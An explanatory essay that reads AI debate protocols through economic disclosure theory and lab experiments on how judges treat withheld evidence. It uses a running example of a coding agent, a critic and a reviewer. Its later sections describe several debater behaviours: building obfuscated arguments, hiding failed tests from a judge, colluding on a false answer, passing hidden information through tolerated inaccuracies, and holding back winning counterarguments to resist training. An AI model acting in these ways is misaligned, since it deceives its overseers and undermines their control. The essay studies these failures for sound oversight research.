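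A judge sometimes does better by choosing at random which fact to check. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a lawyer seeks a client's release by claiming that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. Suppose each witness could have given any of ten accounts, with all 100 pairs equally likely. The client should be released unless the accounts agree, which they do in ten of the pairs, but in those cases the lawyer can misreport one account. A judge who picks a witness at random catches the lie half the time, and so is wrong in 5 percent of all cases on average. The best rule without randomness is wrong in 9 percent.

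With two facts to choose from, the best rule's error rate is never above one third. The rule is also always credible, meaning the advocate has a best response that gives the judge reason to follow it. So the judge gains nothing by committing to the rule in advance, provided the judge and the advocate settle on the right equilibrium.

### Several advocates

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) study commitment by the judge when there are several advocates. Gieczewski and Titova place their paper among work that focuses on the equilibrium that is best for the judge, which often gives the judge as much as commitment could.

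The salary example suggests why adding advocates need not make commitment valuable. Suppose two professors, each with independent evidence as in the first version, compete for one job, and the dean wants to hire the more valuable professor. The dean chooses a professor who shows good evidence, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random between two silent professors worth 50 on average. The person hired is worth 67.5 on average, compared with 71.25 if the dean could see all the evidence. Professors would admit to rejections only if that gave them at least as good a chance of the job as staying silent. Giving them that chance would move the job toward people worth 30 and away from people worth 60.

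### What a counterargument means

When advocates are opposed and time is short, the judge can also choose the rules of the debate. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look for the best rules when the judge can hear only two pieces of evidence. Suppose the module has taken five signed tests, all 32 combinations of passes and failures are equally likely, and it deserves approval if it passed at least three. The agent may show only passes, the critic may show only failures, and neither may say anything else.

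| Format | Wrong decisions under the best rule, out of 32 |
| --- | --- |
| The agent shows two passes and the critic is absent | 4 |
| The agent and the critic each show one result at the same time | 5 |
| The agent shows one result and the critic then replies | 3 |

Even with the agent alone, the choice of rule matters a lot. A reviewer who approves after any two passes is wrong in ten cases, because every module with exactly two passes gets through. A better rule is to approve only if the agent shows two passes among tests 1, 2 and 3, or passes on both 4 and 5. Every module with three passes can meet this requirement, but only four of the ten modules with two passes can.

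Hearing a reply reduces the number of mistakes to three if the reviewer uses the following rule.

| The agent shows a pass on | The reviewer rejects only if the critic shows a failure on |
| --- | --- |
| test 1 | test 2 |
| test 2 | test 3 or 5 |
| test 3 | test 4 |
| test 4 | test 2 or 5 |
| test 5 | test 1 or 4 |

Suppose the agent shows that test 1 passed, and the critic replies that test 3 failed. The reviewer approves the module. If the agent had instead shown that test 2 passed, the reviewer would have rejected the module after the same reply. The five tests are independent and equally informative, so nothing about test 3 makes it a better answer to a pass on 2 than to a pass on 1. Fixed weights can't explain the rule either, because a failure on 3 defeats a pass on 2, and a failure on 2 defeats a pass on 1, but a failure on 3 doesn't defeat a pass on 1.

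The reviewer can infer more from the critic's reply than it states, because the reviewer knows what else the critic could have said. A critic who could show a failure on test 2 would have done so and won. So when the critic shows a failure on test 3 instead, the reviewer can conclude that test 2 passed. Four combinations of results are consistent with passes on tests 1 and 2 and a failure on test 3, and three of them deserve approval.

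If the critic shows a failure on test 2, the agent's choice to open with test 1 suggests that it had no winning argument. An agent whose module had passed tests 3 and 4 would have opened with test 3, which the critic couldn't have answered. The rule still wrongly approves modules that passed only tests 1 and 2, or only tests 3 and 4, and wrongly rejects modules that passed only tests 1, 3 and 5.

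Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already treat some replies as better than others for no obvious reason. They asked students in Tel Aviv how to answer someone who argues that education is getting worse in the world's capitals and cites Bangkok. The students could cite improvements in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78 percent of 62 students chose Brussels. A third question asked for the better answer to an expert's report on Tuesday's television, and 69 percent of 58 students preferred a report on Wednesday's to one on Thursday's. These small surveys show that people don't just count arguments, but they don't show that people use anything like the best rule.

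The three remaining mistakes come from the ban on unsupported claims. Under Lipman and Seppi's rule, the agent could claim that three specific tests passed, and the critic could refute this by showing that one of them failed. The reviewer would then always decide correctly after seeing at most one result. A reviewer with little time may therefore do better with an unsupported claim that the critic has one chance to refute than with two pieces of evidence.

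### How hard it is to find a good rule

In these examples, we can find the best rule by hand. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020) ask how hard it is to find the best rule in general, when a judge must accept or reject and an advocate always wants acceptance. Each instance of the problem specifies the possible states, their probabilities, the messages available in each state, and the right decision in each.

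A judge who ignores all evidence and always makes whichever of the two decisions is right more often will be correct at least half the time, so this crude rule is within a factor of two of the best one. Hoefer and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a factor smaller than two by any fixed margin is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it for every such problem unless P = NP.

This result concerns the worst case, and many natural problems are much easier. An efficient algorithm finds the best rule if the advocate can prove any true statement about the state, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, or if only one state deserves acceptance. If each state has at most two available messages, an efficient algorithm comes within a factor of 1.1 of the optimum. With at most *d* messages, the guaranteed factor is 2 − 1/*d*², which approaches the crude factor of two as *d* grows.

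If the judge doesn't commit to a rule in advance, some equilibrium of the game is always easy to compute, but it may be a poor one for the judge. Hoefer and colleagues show that the judge's worst equilibrium can be only half as good as the best announced rule. The best equilibrium is exactly as good as that rule, as Glazer and Rubinstein had already found. So in this setting, announcing a rule helps only by steering everyone to a good equilibrium, and finding the rule to announce may be hard.

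An advocate who can commit to a disclosure plan in advance faces an even harder problem. In general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a plan within a factor of the best one much smaller than the number of states, again unless P = NP.

### People who dislike hiding evidence

Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested the equivalence theorem in an experiment with a simple evidence game. One person has evidence about the quality of their own work, and another sets a reward meant to match that quality. The experiment compared two versions of the game. In one, the second person sets the reward after seeing what the first discloses. In the other, the second person commits beforehand to a reward for each possible disclosure, including no disclosure.

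Osun and Ozbay found that commitment raised rewards overall and made them more accurate, although in theory the results should be the same with or without it. They attribute the difference to lying aversion. Some people will show unfavorable evidence even when doing so is against their interest, and a judge who can commit can use this.

In the salary example, suppose that professors with bad evidence would give up 10 in salary to avoid hiding it. Without commitment, the dean would pay 30 for bad evidence and at least 50 for silence, so these professors would still hide it. With commitment, the dean can promise about 43 for bad evidence and 53 for silence. The professors then show their rejections, and the average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. The promise has to be binding because the dean would otherwise pay a professor who shows a rejection only 30, which is what that professor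 is worth. The example explains the gain in accuracy but not the higher rewards, since the average salary is 60 either way.

The dean's gain depends on how much the professors dislike hiding evidence. If they would give up only 1 in salary to avoid it, the best rule lowers the error from 150 to about 140. If they would give up nothing, the dean is back to paying 50 to professors who reveal no evidence.

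## AI debate protocols read as disclosure games

The designers of an AI debate gain commitment power by fixing the training reward, but the protocol determines whether the debate meets the other premises of disclosure theory. The protocol closest to a disclosure game is the feature debate, which Kovařík and Carey define in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*

### Feature debates

A feature is an elementary fact about the world, such as the brightness of one pixel in an image or the result of one test. The answer to the question is the value of a function f of the features, between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature.

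1. Each debater gives an answer, a₁ or a₂, without seeing the other's.
2. Chance decides who speaks first. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge works out f̂, the average value of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features.
4. Debater 1 receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of this amount.

A debater therefore wins by giving an answer closer than the opponent's to the judge's final belief. Debaters can't misstate a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this by arguing that the opponent could point out the lie, and the judge could then test that feature and penalize the liar.

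The evidence is verifiable, and the debaters are fully informed and opposed to each other. The judge calculates its belief f̂ perfectly from the features they reveal, but doesn't consider why they chose those features.

Suppose the payment module has taken ten tests, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, and deserves approval only if it passed all ten. It passed all ten, so the true value of f is 1. The coding agent argues for approval and the critic argues against it.

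If each side can reveal ten features, the agent reveals all ten passes, and the reviewer approves the module whatever the critic does. Kovařík and Carey prove that a feature debate always leads to the truth if f depends on at most N features, because either debater alone can then reveal every relevant feature. Milgrom and Roberts's naive judge reached the right decision for the same reason.

Now suppose each side can reveal only six features. The agent reveals six passes, and the critic reveals only irrelevant facts, such as the color of the buttons. The reviewer gives the other four tests a 1 in 16 chance of having all passed, so f̂ is about 6 percent and the reviewer rejects a sound module. Two well-trained debaters would both answer "6 percent" from the start, because the payoff rewards them for predicting the judge.

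A reviewer who noticed what the critic left out would avoid this mistake. A critic who knew of a failed test would have shown it, so one who talks about buttons instead must not know of any.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side has to reveal many features while the other only has to avoid helping. They describe two other kinds of difficult question. If the reviewer wants to know whether the number of passes is odd or even, their belief stays at 50 percent until they have seen all ten results. The other kind lets a debater stall. The critic might reveal that the module uses a library with a known flaw, and the agent then has to spend a turn revealing that someone has patched it. If each such problem takes several turns to explain away, the agent may run out of turns before it reaches the main point.

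One suggested check on a debate is to reverse the order of speaking. If the judge's final belief depends on who speaks last, the possible error is at least half the difference between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders. But the check can miss serious failures. In the example with six turns each, the order makes no difference, and the judge's belief is still 94 points too low.

### Independent evidence and a judge with limited patience

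Debates work better when each feature is an independent piece of evidence about the answer. The features' effects on the judge's log odds then add up, so each debater reveals its strongest features and the order of speaking doesn't matter. The judge's error in log odds is the strength of the evidence the agent had no time to show minus that of the evidence the critic had no time to show.

The original ten-test example fits this description. Each pass doubles the odds that the module is sound, and each failure divides them by three. Starting from even odds, six passes and four failures give a full-information belief of 44 percent that the module is sound.

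| Features each side can reveal | Results revealed | Reviewer's belief that the module is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 pass, 1 failure | 40% |
| 2 | 2 passes, 2 failures | 31% |
| 3 | 3 passes, 3 failures | 23% |
| 4 | 4 passes, 4 failures | 16% |
| 5 | 5 passes, 4 failures | 28% |
| 6 | 6 passes, 4 failures | 44% |

A longer debate can make the judge less accurate for a while. Failures are stronger evidence than passes here, so each extra pair of results lowers the judge's estimate until the critic has no failures left to reveal.

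A reviewer who knows there were ten tests can do better. With five turns each, the critic uses the last one on something irrelevant, so the reviewer can infer that the one hidden result is a pass. With four turns each, the reviewer can't make this inference but can still limit the error. If the debaters showed their strongest evidence first, neither of the two hidden results is stronger evidence than a failure, so the reviewer's odds are within a factor of nine of the true odds.

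The judge may also be unable to take in a whole feature at once, so in another version of the game each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, starting with the most significant. Suppose f varies by at most L in total and feature i accounts for at most 1/2ⁱ of that variation. Kovařík and Carey show that after N turns each, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, which is L/16 for N = 16 and about L/1,000 for N = 100.

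A judge with little time can also learn from how selective each side can be. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who has time to check four historical precedents from each of two economists. One economist has 32 supporting precedents and the other has 8, and the politician wants to favor the one with more. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell who has more by counting the precedents they present.

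Instead, the politician can publish a random ranking of all possible precedents in advance and side with whoever shows the higher-ranked one. The economist with 32 of the 40 precedents then wins 80 percent of the time. If the politician ranks every possible set of four precedents, the economist with more evidence has 35,960 sets to choose from and the other has 70, so the right side wins 99.8 percent of the time. However, the politician would have to rank about 65 million sets, because he recognizes 200 possible precedents.

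In general, the error of a ranking rule shrinks in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' options. Other rules do much better if each side knows what the other could show. But determining whether a rule that never errs exists is NP-complete, and these methods assume that the side with more evidence should win.

Kovařík and Carey expect real debates to improve on feature debates because real debaters can make broad claims and then have to stand by them. In the example where six turns weren't enough, the agent could claim that all ten tests passed, and the critic would have to point to one that failed. This is Lipman and Seppi's rule of believing a claim unless someone refutes it, which works only if the opponent can find the refutation.

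### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong although neither can identify the error.

For example, a fast test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors, and there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of the ten claims is false, but has to guess which. Whichever range it picks, the dishonest debater divides it into ten again. After many rounds, the judge checks a tiny range, which almost certainly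 contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

In disclosure terms, the refutation exists and the rules allow the honest debater to state it, but the debater can't find it. It can only say that some step is probably wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge hears the same thing in both cases. Lipman and Seppi's refutability condition therefore fails in practice, even though every false claim has a refutation in principle.

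More suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because a judge who rejects every long argument will reject the true ones too. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a 100-step argument contains one false step. If the judge checks a random step and finds it correct, that chance falls only to 49.7 percent.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the example with prime numbers would fool a real judge, who might learn that finding factors is much harder than finding a mistake in a short proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A dishonest debater constructs one by picking a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports its answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, it is either defending a true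 claim or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

Honest arguments on the same questions were also long and depended on many steps. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to favor the honest side. They conclude that we can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. This requires the argument to be short, or to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

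### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that relies on robust arguments. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true and never has to find a flaw. In the running example, the agent is the prover and the critic is the estimator. The designers set the number of rounds, d, and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts.

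1. The agent answers the question yes or no, and the critic states the probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a random yes or no with that probability, and the agent earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The agent says whether the critic's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The agent splits the claim into a few subclaims whose answers together settle it.
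4. The critic states how likely each combination of answers to the subclaims is.
5. The protocol draws one combination using the critic's probabilities and works out what it implies for the original claim. The agent gains if the result differs from the critic's earlier probability in the direction the agent named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The critic's payoff is the opposite.
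6. The agent picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim in place of the original.
7. After d rounds, a copy of the agent that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the last claim. A human judges this evidence, and the agent gains or loses according to how the verdict compares with the critic's probability.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching the critic late in the debate makes up for earlier losses.

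Suppose the agent claims that the huge number is prime and offers ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. The critic says that the number is certainly not prime and that exactly one range contains a factor, with a 10 percent chance for each. Every combination the protocol draws then implies that the number isn't prime, which agrees with the critic's first estimate, so the agent gains nothing in step 5. It could gain later only if it knew better than the critic which range contains the factor, which it doesn't.

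A dishonest critic could use the same reply against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and the critic insists that exactly one is false without saying which. Its probability for each subclaim is only 10 points off, but its estimate for the whole claim is completely wrong. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it excludes arguments whose conclusions can be reversed by such small errors in the subclaim probabilities.

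An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because if exactly one answer, chosen at random, is wrong, each answer is wrong with probability 1/10 but the conclusion is always overturned. If the claim is instead that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do, the answers about a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

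Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest agent can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the critic does. If the agent answers only a fraction of the questions correctly, some critic can hold its average payoff to about that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1). So an agent trained against critics that always adapt to it does best by answering nearly every question correctly. This version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from how the preprint defined stability.

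The critic needs more computing power than the agent, and the extra amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. The reward for honesty can also be small. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, it is 1/256, while the stake in the last round is 1. The guarantee concerns the average over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one.

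If a true answer has no stable argument, the agent defending it loses. In disclosure terms, the agent bears the burden of proof, and an unstable argument doesn't count as proof. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, accept this drawback because instability makes the protocol less useful without making it endorse false answers. The maximally skeptical reviewer made the same trade-off, since it never overrated a module but was unfair to honest agents with nothing to show.

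### Checking a robust argument at random

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same kind of argument more simply, and the critic no longer has to estimate probabilities.

1. The agent answers the question, splits it into subclaims and answers each of those. Its answers to the subclaims must imply its answer to the question.
2. The critic checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the agent loses immediately.
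3. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
4. After d rounds, a human judges the last subclaim. The agent wins if the human agrees with its answer.

Suppose the agent claims that most of the 99 papers on a topic support a method. If the claim is false, some of the papers the agent lists as supporting the method do not support it. The table shows how often checking one listed paper at random would find such a paper.

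| Papers listed as supporting the method | Fewest that must be false if the claim is false | Chance that a random check finds a false one | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The chance of finding a false paper is one divided by the sensitivity. For other kinds of argument, the critic gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. It chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and this sum is the sensitivity, ρ. If the agent's answer is false, a subclaim drawn at random in proportion to its weight is therefore false with probability at least 1/ρ, and the final human judgment exposes the agent with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

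With ρ at 4 and three rounds, one debate catches a false answer at least 1 time in 64, and 293 debates catch it at least 99 percent of the time. Each debate takes one human judgment. If every claim had 99 subclaims, a human checking every claim at the lowest level would make about 970,000 judgments.

An honest agent that can answer every subclaim of a robust enough argument wins whatever the critic does. If the agent's answer is false, the critic can follow the steps above and win with near certainty over enough debates, whatever the agent does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both on every individual question, so neither has to predict how the other will play. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the critic's winning strategy may depend on the agent's in complicated ways.

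The critic here hardly acts as an advocate. It needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which subclaims are false. Its job resembles that of the inspector who checked silent agents at random, with an extra rule against arguments for which random checks don't work.

Jiawei Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses people only to answer yes-or-no questions could need far fewer human judgments than this protocol. Suppose the best argument for an answer has d levels and a sensitivity of ρ at each one. To be wrong with probability at most e, a judge needs at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ human judgments, which is 63 in the example if e is 1 percent. With fewer, there is always some set of errors that would overturn the conclusion and that the judge would probably miss. This is true even if the judge sees the whole argument and has an honest critic's help, provided that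 the questions at the lowest level are all different.

The judge may not need an opposing debater for some computations whose results tolerate errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, design protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. One of these protocols works if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers it depends on were wrong.

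The random checks also don't find evidence that the agent left off its list. Suppose there are 150 papers, and the agent lists only 99, of which 66 support the method. The other 51 all oppose it, so only 44 percent of all the papers support it. Every subclaim is true and the argument is stable, so the random checks find nothing wrong. The protocol rules this out by assuming that everyone has agreed on a procedure that accepts a list of subclaims only if the right answers to them settle the question. That procedure would have to detect the 51 missing papers, because the critic has no separate move for adding them. Cao and Sun's averaging judge needed a complete list of evidence for a similar reason.

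### Too little time or too little evidence

Complexity theory usually assumes a judge who can look at any part of the problem but has too little time or ability to work through it all. The judge in disclosure theory reasons perfectly but sees only what the advocates show.

A judge who can look anywhere can decide after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and a second debater points to a step it says is wrong. The judge reads the location of that step and checks it, which takes about 23 bits of reading for a computation with a million steps. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the second debater can always find a wrong step if there is one, and that the judge can look up any part of the input.

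A judge who sees only what the agent forwards has no such protection. Suppose the agent removes the four failures from the test record before the debate begins, then calculates from the six passes that the module is 98 percent likely to be sound. Every step of the calculation is correct, so the critic can't find an error in it, and the judge accepts a conclusion that the full record contradicts. The critic can help only if it has the missing results and the protocol lets it present them.

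Disclosure theory has the opposite weakness. The full-information decision is a sensible goal for a reviewer with ten test results, but it means much less for one with a million lines of code, who could have access to all of it and still miss the fault.

The table sets out how AI debate compares with the main premises of disclosure theory.

| Premise | In AI debate |
| --- | --- |
| Advocates can't fake evidence | True of quotations and test results that the judge can check, but not of most arguments |
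| The judge knows what the advocates could prove | Often true when both debaters have read the same document, but false when a refutation exists and is too hard to find |
| Advocates want opposite decisions | True if researchers assign opposing answers and make the rewards zero-sum |
| The judge understands why evidence is missing | Not part of feature debates or the complexity-theory protocols |
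| The advocates' aims are fixed | False, because training changes them |

Whether AI systems oppose each other depends on how designers set up the debate. In *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), several AI systems give their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and then present one piece of evidence per round. If they all give the same answer, the human has to accept that answer without a debate. Systems that shared an interest in a false answer could therefore all give it and never have to reveal any evidence.

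Debaters have some freedom in what they disclose even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a protocol that tolerates small inaccuracies in what a debater reports. A debater can use this tolerance to convey unrelated information without hurting its chance of winning. It may convey only a tiny amount per round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This information doesn't affect the decision under debate, but it could influence the judge's later decisions.

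Economists have had the least reason to question the last premise in the table, that the sender's goals are fixed. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a UK AI Security Institute research agenda that cites Milgrom's work on disclosure, asks how an AI system's best way of revealing information interacts with debate, and under what assumptions debate protocols fail. It points out that the sender in most economic models has fixed goals, while reinforcement learning can change an AI system's goals in response to what it has just done.

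Designers could try to train AI systems to dislike hiding evidence, which could help the judge. In Osun and Ozbay's experiment, people with this dislike made a committed judge more accurate. But an AI system that knows it is in training may want to avoid being changed. Buhl and colleagues warn that debaters might hold back certain good counterarguments that would win, so that training doesn't reinforce them. A critic's silence would then not show that it has no answer, and a judge who approved the module because the critic showed no failure could be wrong.

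## Do people and language models treat silence with suspicion?

Most AI debate protocols don't ask the judge to consider why evidence is missing, but a judge might do so anyway. Economists have tested whether people do this in disclosure games played for money, and researchers have started to run similar games between language models. People typically correct for missing evidence, but less than they should in theory. There is less evidence on language models, and it is harder to interpret.

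In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied the basic game, in which an advocate learns a number and either shows it to a judge or says nothing, and the judge then guesses the number. The judge earns more for an accurate guess, and the advocate earns more for a high one. In theory, the advocate should show every number except the lowest. In the laboratory, advocates showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected judges to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many judges were not suspicious enough of silence.

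Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran a close copy of the version without feedback and a second version with two advocates at the University of Nottingham, with 173 participants in total. Everyone played 30 rounds, and in each round the computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The judge could earn up to 110 points in a round, and lost 20 for being off by one and about 53 for being off by two.

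| Number | Shown by a lone advocate | Shown by one of two competing advocates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

The numbers that lone advocates hid averaged 1.85, but judges guessed 2.29 on average. A judge who read nothing into silence would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. The judges therefore lowered their guesses by about 62 percent of the correct amount.

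Every five rounds, Sheth also asked the judges how often they thought advocates showed each number. The judges underestimated how often advocates showed the middle numbers, so they thought the numbers advocates withheld were higher than they really were. But their answers implied a hidden average of about 1.99, and most of their error came from guessing higher than that.

The judges improved slowly, even though nobody told them what the advocates had hidden. Across both versions, their average guess about a silent advocate fell by 0.017 per round, or about half a point over the whole session. A reviewer who approves software may be in a similar position, because they rarely find out which test results an agent left out.

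### When the judge corrects only partway

In the example with four grades, unraveling starts because the reviewer marks silence down to the average of the grades that the coding agent would hide. Suppose the reviewer makes only a fraction k of this correction, so that

value of silence = k × average hidden grade + (1 − k) × 2.5.

The agent shows any grade above this value and hides the rest.

| Share of the correction made | Value of silence | Grades the agent hides | Average squared error |
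| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.5 | 1 and 2 | 0.625 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 1 and 2 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outcome depends on whether an agent with a grade of 2 shows it. The agent always hides the grade if k is below one third and always shows it if k is above one half. Between those values, there is one equilibrium in which the agent hides the grade and another in which it shows it. A reviewer who makes 60 percent of the correction (k = 0.6) therefore learns three of the four grades exactly, but still overrates the worst modules by 0.6.

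The agent faces the same choice if a fraction k of reviewers are skeptical and make the full correction, the rest make none, and the agent doesn't know which kind it will get. When fewer than a third are skeptical, the agent hides a 2, and even a skeptical reviewer can't distinguish it from a 1. When more than half are skeptical, the agent shows a 2 to everyone, so the unsuspicious reviewers benefit too.

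When more grades are possible, partial skepticism leaves more of them hidden. If the grade can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent hides grades below (1 − k) ÷ (2 − k). A reviewer who makes half of the correction (k = 0.5) misses the lowest third of grades, and one who makes 90 percent of it (k = 0.9) misses the lowest 9 percent.

Sheth's results roughly fit this pattern. Judges guessed 2.29 on average when an advocate stayed silent, so hiding a 2 raised the average guess and hiding a 3 lowered it. Lone advocates hid three quarters of their 2s and showed most of their 3s.

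### Two advocates competing for one judge

In Sheth's second version, two advocates each received their own number, and the judge guessed both numbers and named a preferred advocate. The computer then paid only one advocate, choosing the preferred one with a 75 percent chance. The advocates competed for the judge's preference, but they did not argue opposite sides of one question, since the judge guessed each number separately.

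When only one of the competing advocates showed a number, judges preferred that advocate about 97 percent of the time. Competing advocates responded by showing 65 percent of their numbers, compared with 58 percent for lone advocates. The hidden numbers were therefore worse, averaging 1.62 instead of 1.85.

The judges didn't adjust their guesses. Their average guess about a silent advocate was 2.23, not significantly different from the 2.29 in the first version, so the overestimate grew from 0.44 to 0.62. Sheth had expected a blank message to look more suspicious beside the other advocate's number, but guesses were about the same whether or not the other advocate had shown one.

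Judges still earned more with two advocates, because they saw more numbers and had to guess less often. Part of this gain came from being able to avoid silent advocates. When Sheth removed that advantage by averaging the judge's earnings over both advocates, the gain was only marginally significant. In an earlier experiment by Penczynski and Zhang, which Sheth cites, competition between sellers in an auction also led to more disclosure, but buyers didn't account for sellers disclosing selectively and ended up no better off.

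Competition may not help if advocates can lie. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, tested a game much like Vaccari's model of costly lies. Adding a second, opposed advocate did not improve the judges' decisions on average, and it roughly doubled the total amount that advocates spent on lying. Judges sometimes trusted false reports and sometimes doubted true ones.

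### When the suspicious reading is unwelcome

A judge may understand what silence implies and still resist the conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* with 464 participants, mostly students in Berlin. Each judge took a 15-question IQ test, then guessed a rank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) in each of ten games. Some judges guessed their own rank on the IQ test in a group of five. Others guessed the rank of a number that the computer had assigned to them, which was unrelated to their ability.

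The advocate knew the rank, but not what it measured. The advocate could send any range of consecutive ranks that contained the true one, such as "between 1 and 3". Half of the advocates earned more if the judge guessed a worse rank, and half earned more if the judge guessed a better one. If the advocate wanted a better guess, a skeptical judge would read "between 1 and 3" as 3. About 70 percent of the time, advocates did what the theory predicts and sent a range that began or ended at the true rank and left the other side as open as possible. For example, an advocate who wanted a better guess when the true rank was 3 would send "no worse than 3".

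Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess about a range on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the judge chose the most skeptical rank in the range, and 0.5 means the judge chose the middle. The table gives the average scores.

| | Rank without personal meaning | Judge's own IQ rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skepticism points to a better rank | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Skepticism points to a worse rank | 0.58 | 0.47 |

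When skepticism implied that the judge had done badly on the IQ test, the average score fell by 0.11, and those judges did slightly worse than if they had picked the middle of the range. When skepticism was flattering, the average score rose from 0.64 to 0.69, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Judges in the unflattering case were also less skeptical when the skeptical guess was 4 or 5 than when it was 2 or 3.

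These results cover 200 judges and 2,000 games, after Hagenbach and Saucet dropped judges who had technical problems or often guessed outside the range they had been shown. The judges wanted to protect their view of their own intelligence. A reviewer who hopes to release a module on time has a different motive, but might be just as reluctant to conclude that the missing tests failed.

The skepticism score was also about 0.02 higher for each additional question that a judge had answered correctly on the IQ test. Weak reasoning and low suspicion, which this theory treats as separate weaknesses, may therefore occur together in practice.

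Hagenbach and Saucet also cite experiments by King and Wallin (1991) and Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) in which advocates disclosed less when they were less likely to have any information, as Dye's model predicts.

### One card shown and one hidden

A judge who has seen some evidence also has to ask why the advocate chose it. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, turned Glazer and Rubinstein's single-check problem into a card game with 192 participants. The advocate holds two cards, each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9, and the judge should accept the hand if the cards add up to at least 11. The advocate, who always wants the judge to accept, first makes a possibly false claim about both cards. The judge then sees one of them.

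In one version, the advocate chose which card to show, and showed the higher one 96 percent of the time. If the judge sees a 6 and the other card could be anything, that card is at least 5 in five cases out of nine, so accepting would be right 56 percent of the time. But if the 6 is the higher card, only 3 of the 11 possible hands are good enough, or 27 percent, so the judge should reject. When the advocate claimed a good hand and the 6 matched the claim, judges still accepted more than 40 percent of the time. They did better with a 7, which is just good enough to accept even if it is the higher card, and accepted about two thirds of those hands.

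In the other version, the judge heard the claims and then chose which card to see. Advocates with bad hands told the truth less than 20 percent of the time in either version. Most advocates with one high card reported it correctly and exaggerated the other. Judges looked at the card with the higher claim only about 65 percent of the time, although this was usually the better choice.

| | Advocate chooses the card | Judge chooses the card |
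| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges' correct decisions | 76.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct decisions under a simple fixed rule | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Best possible response to these advocates | 82.7% | 85.3% |

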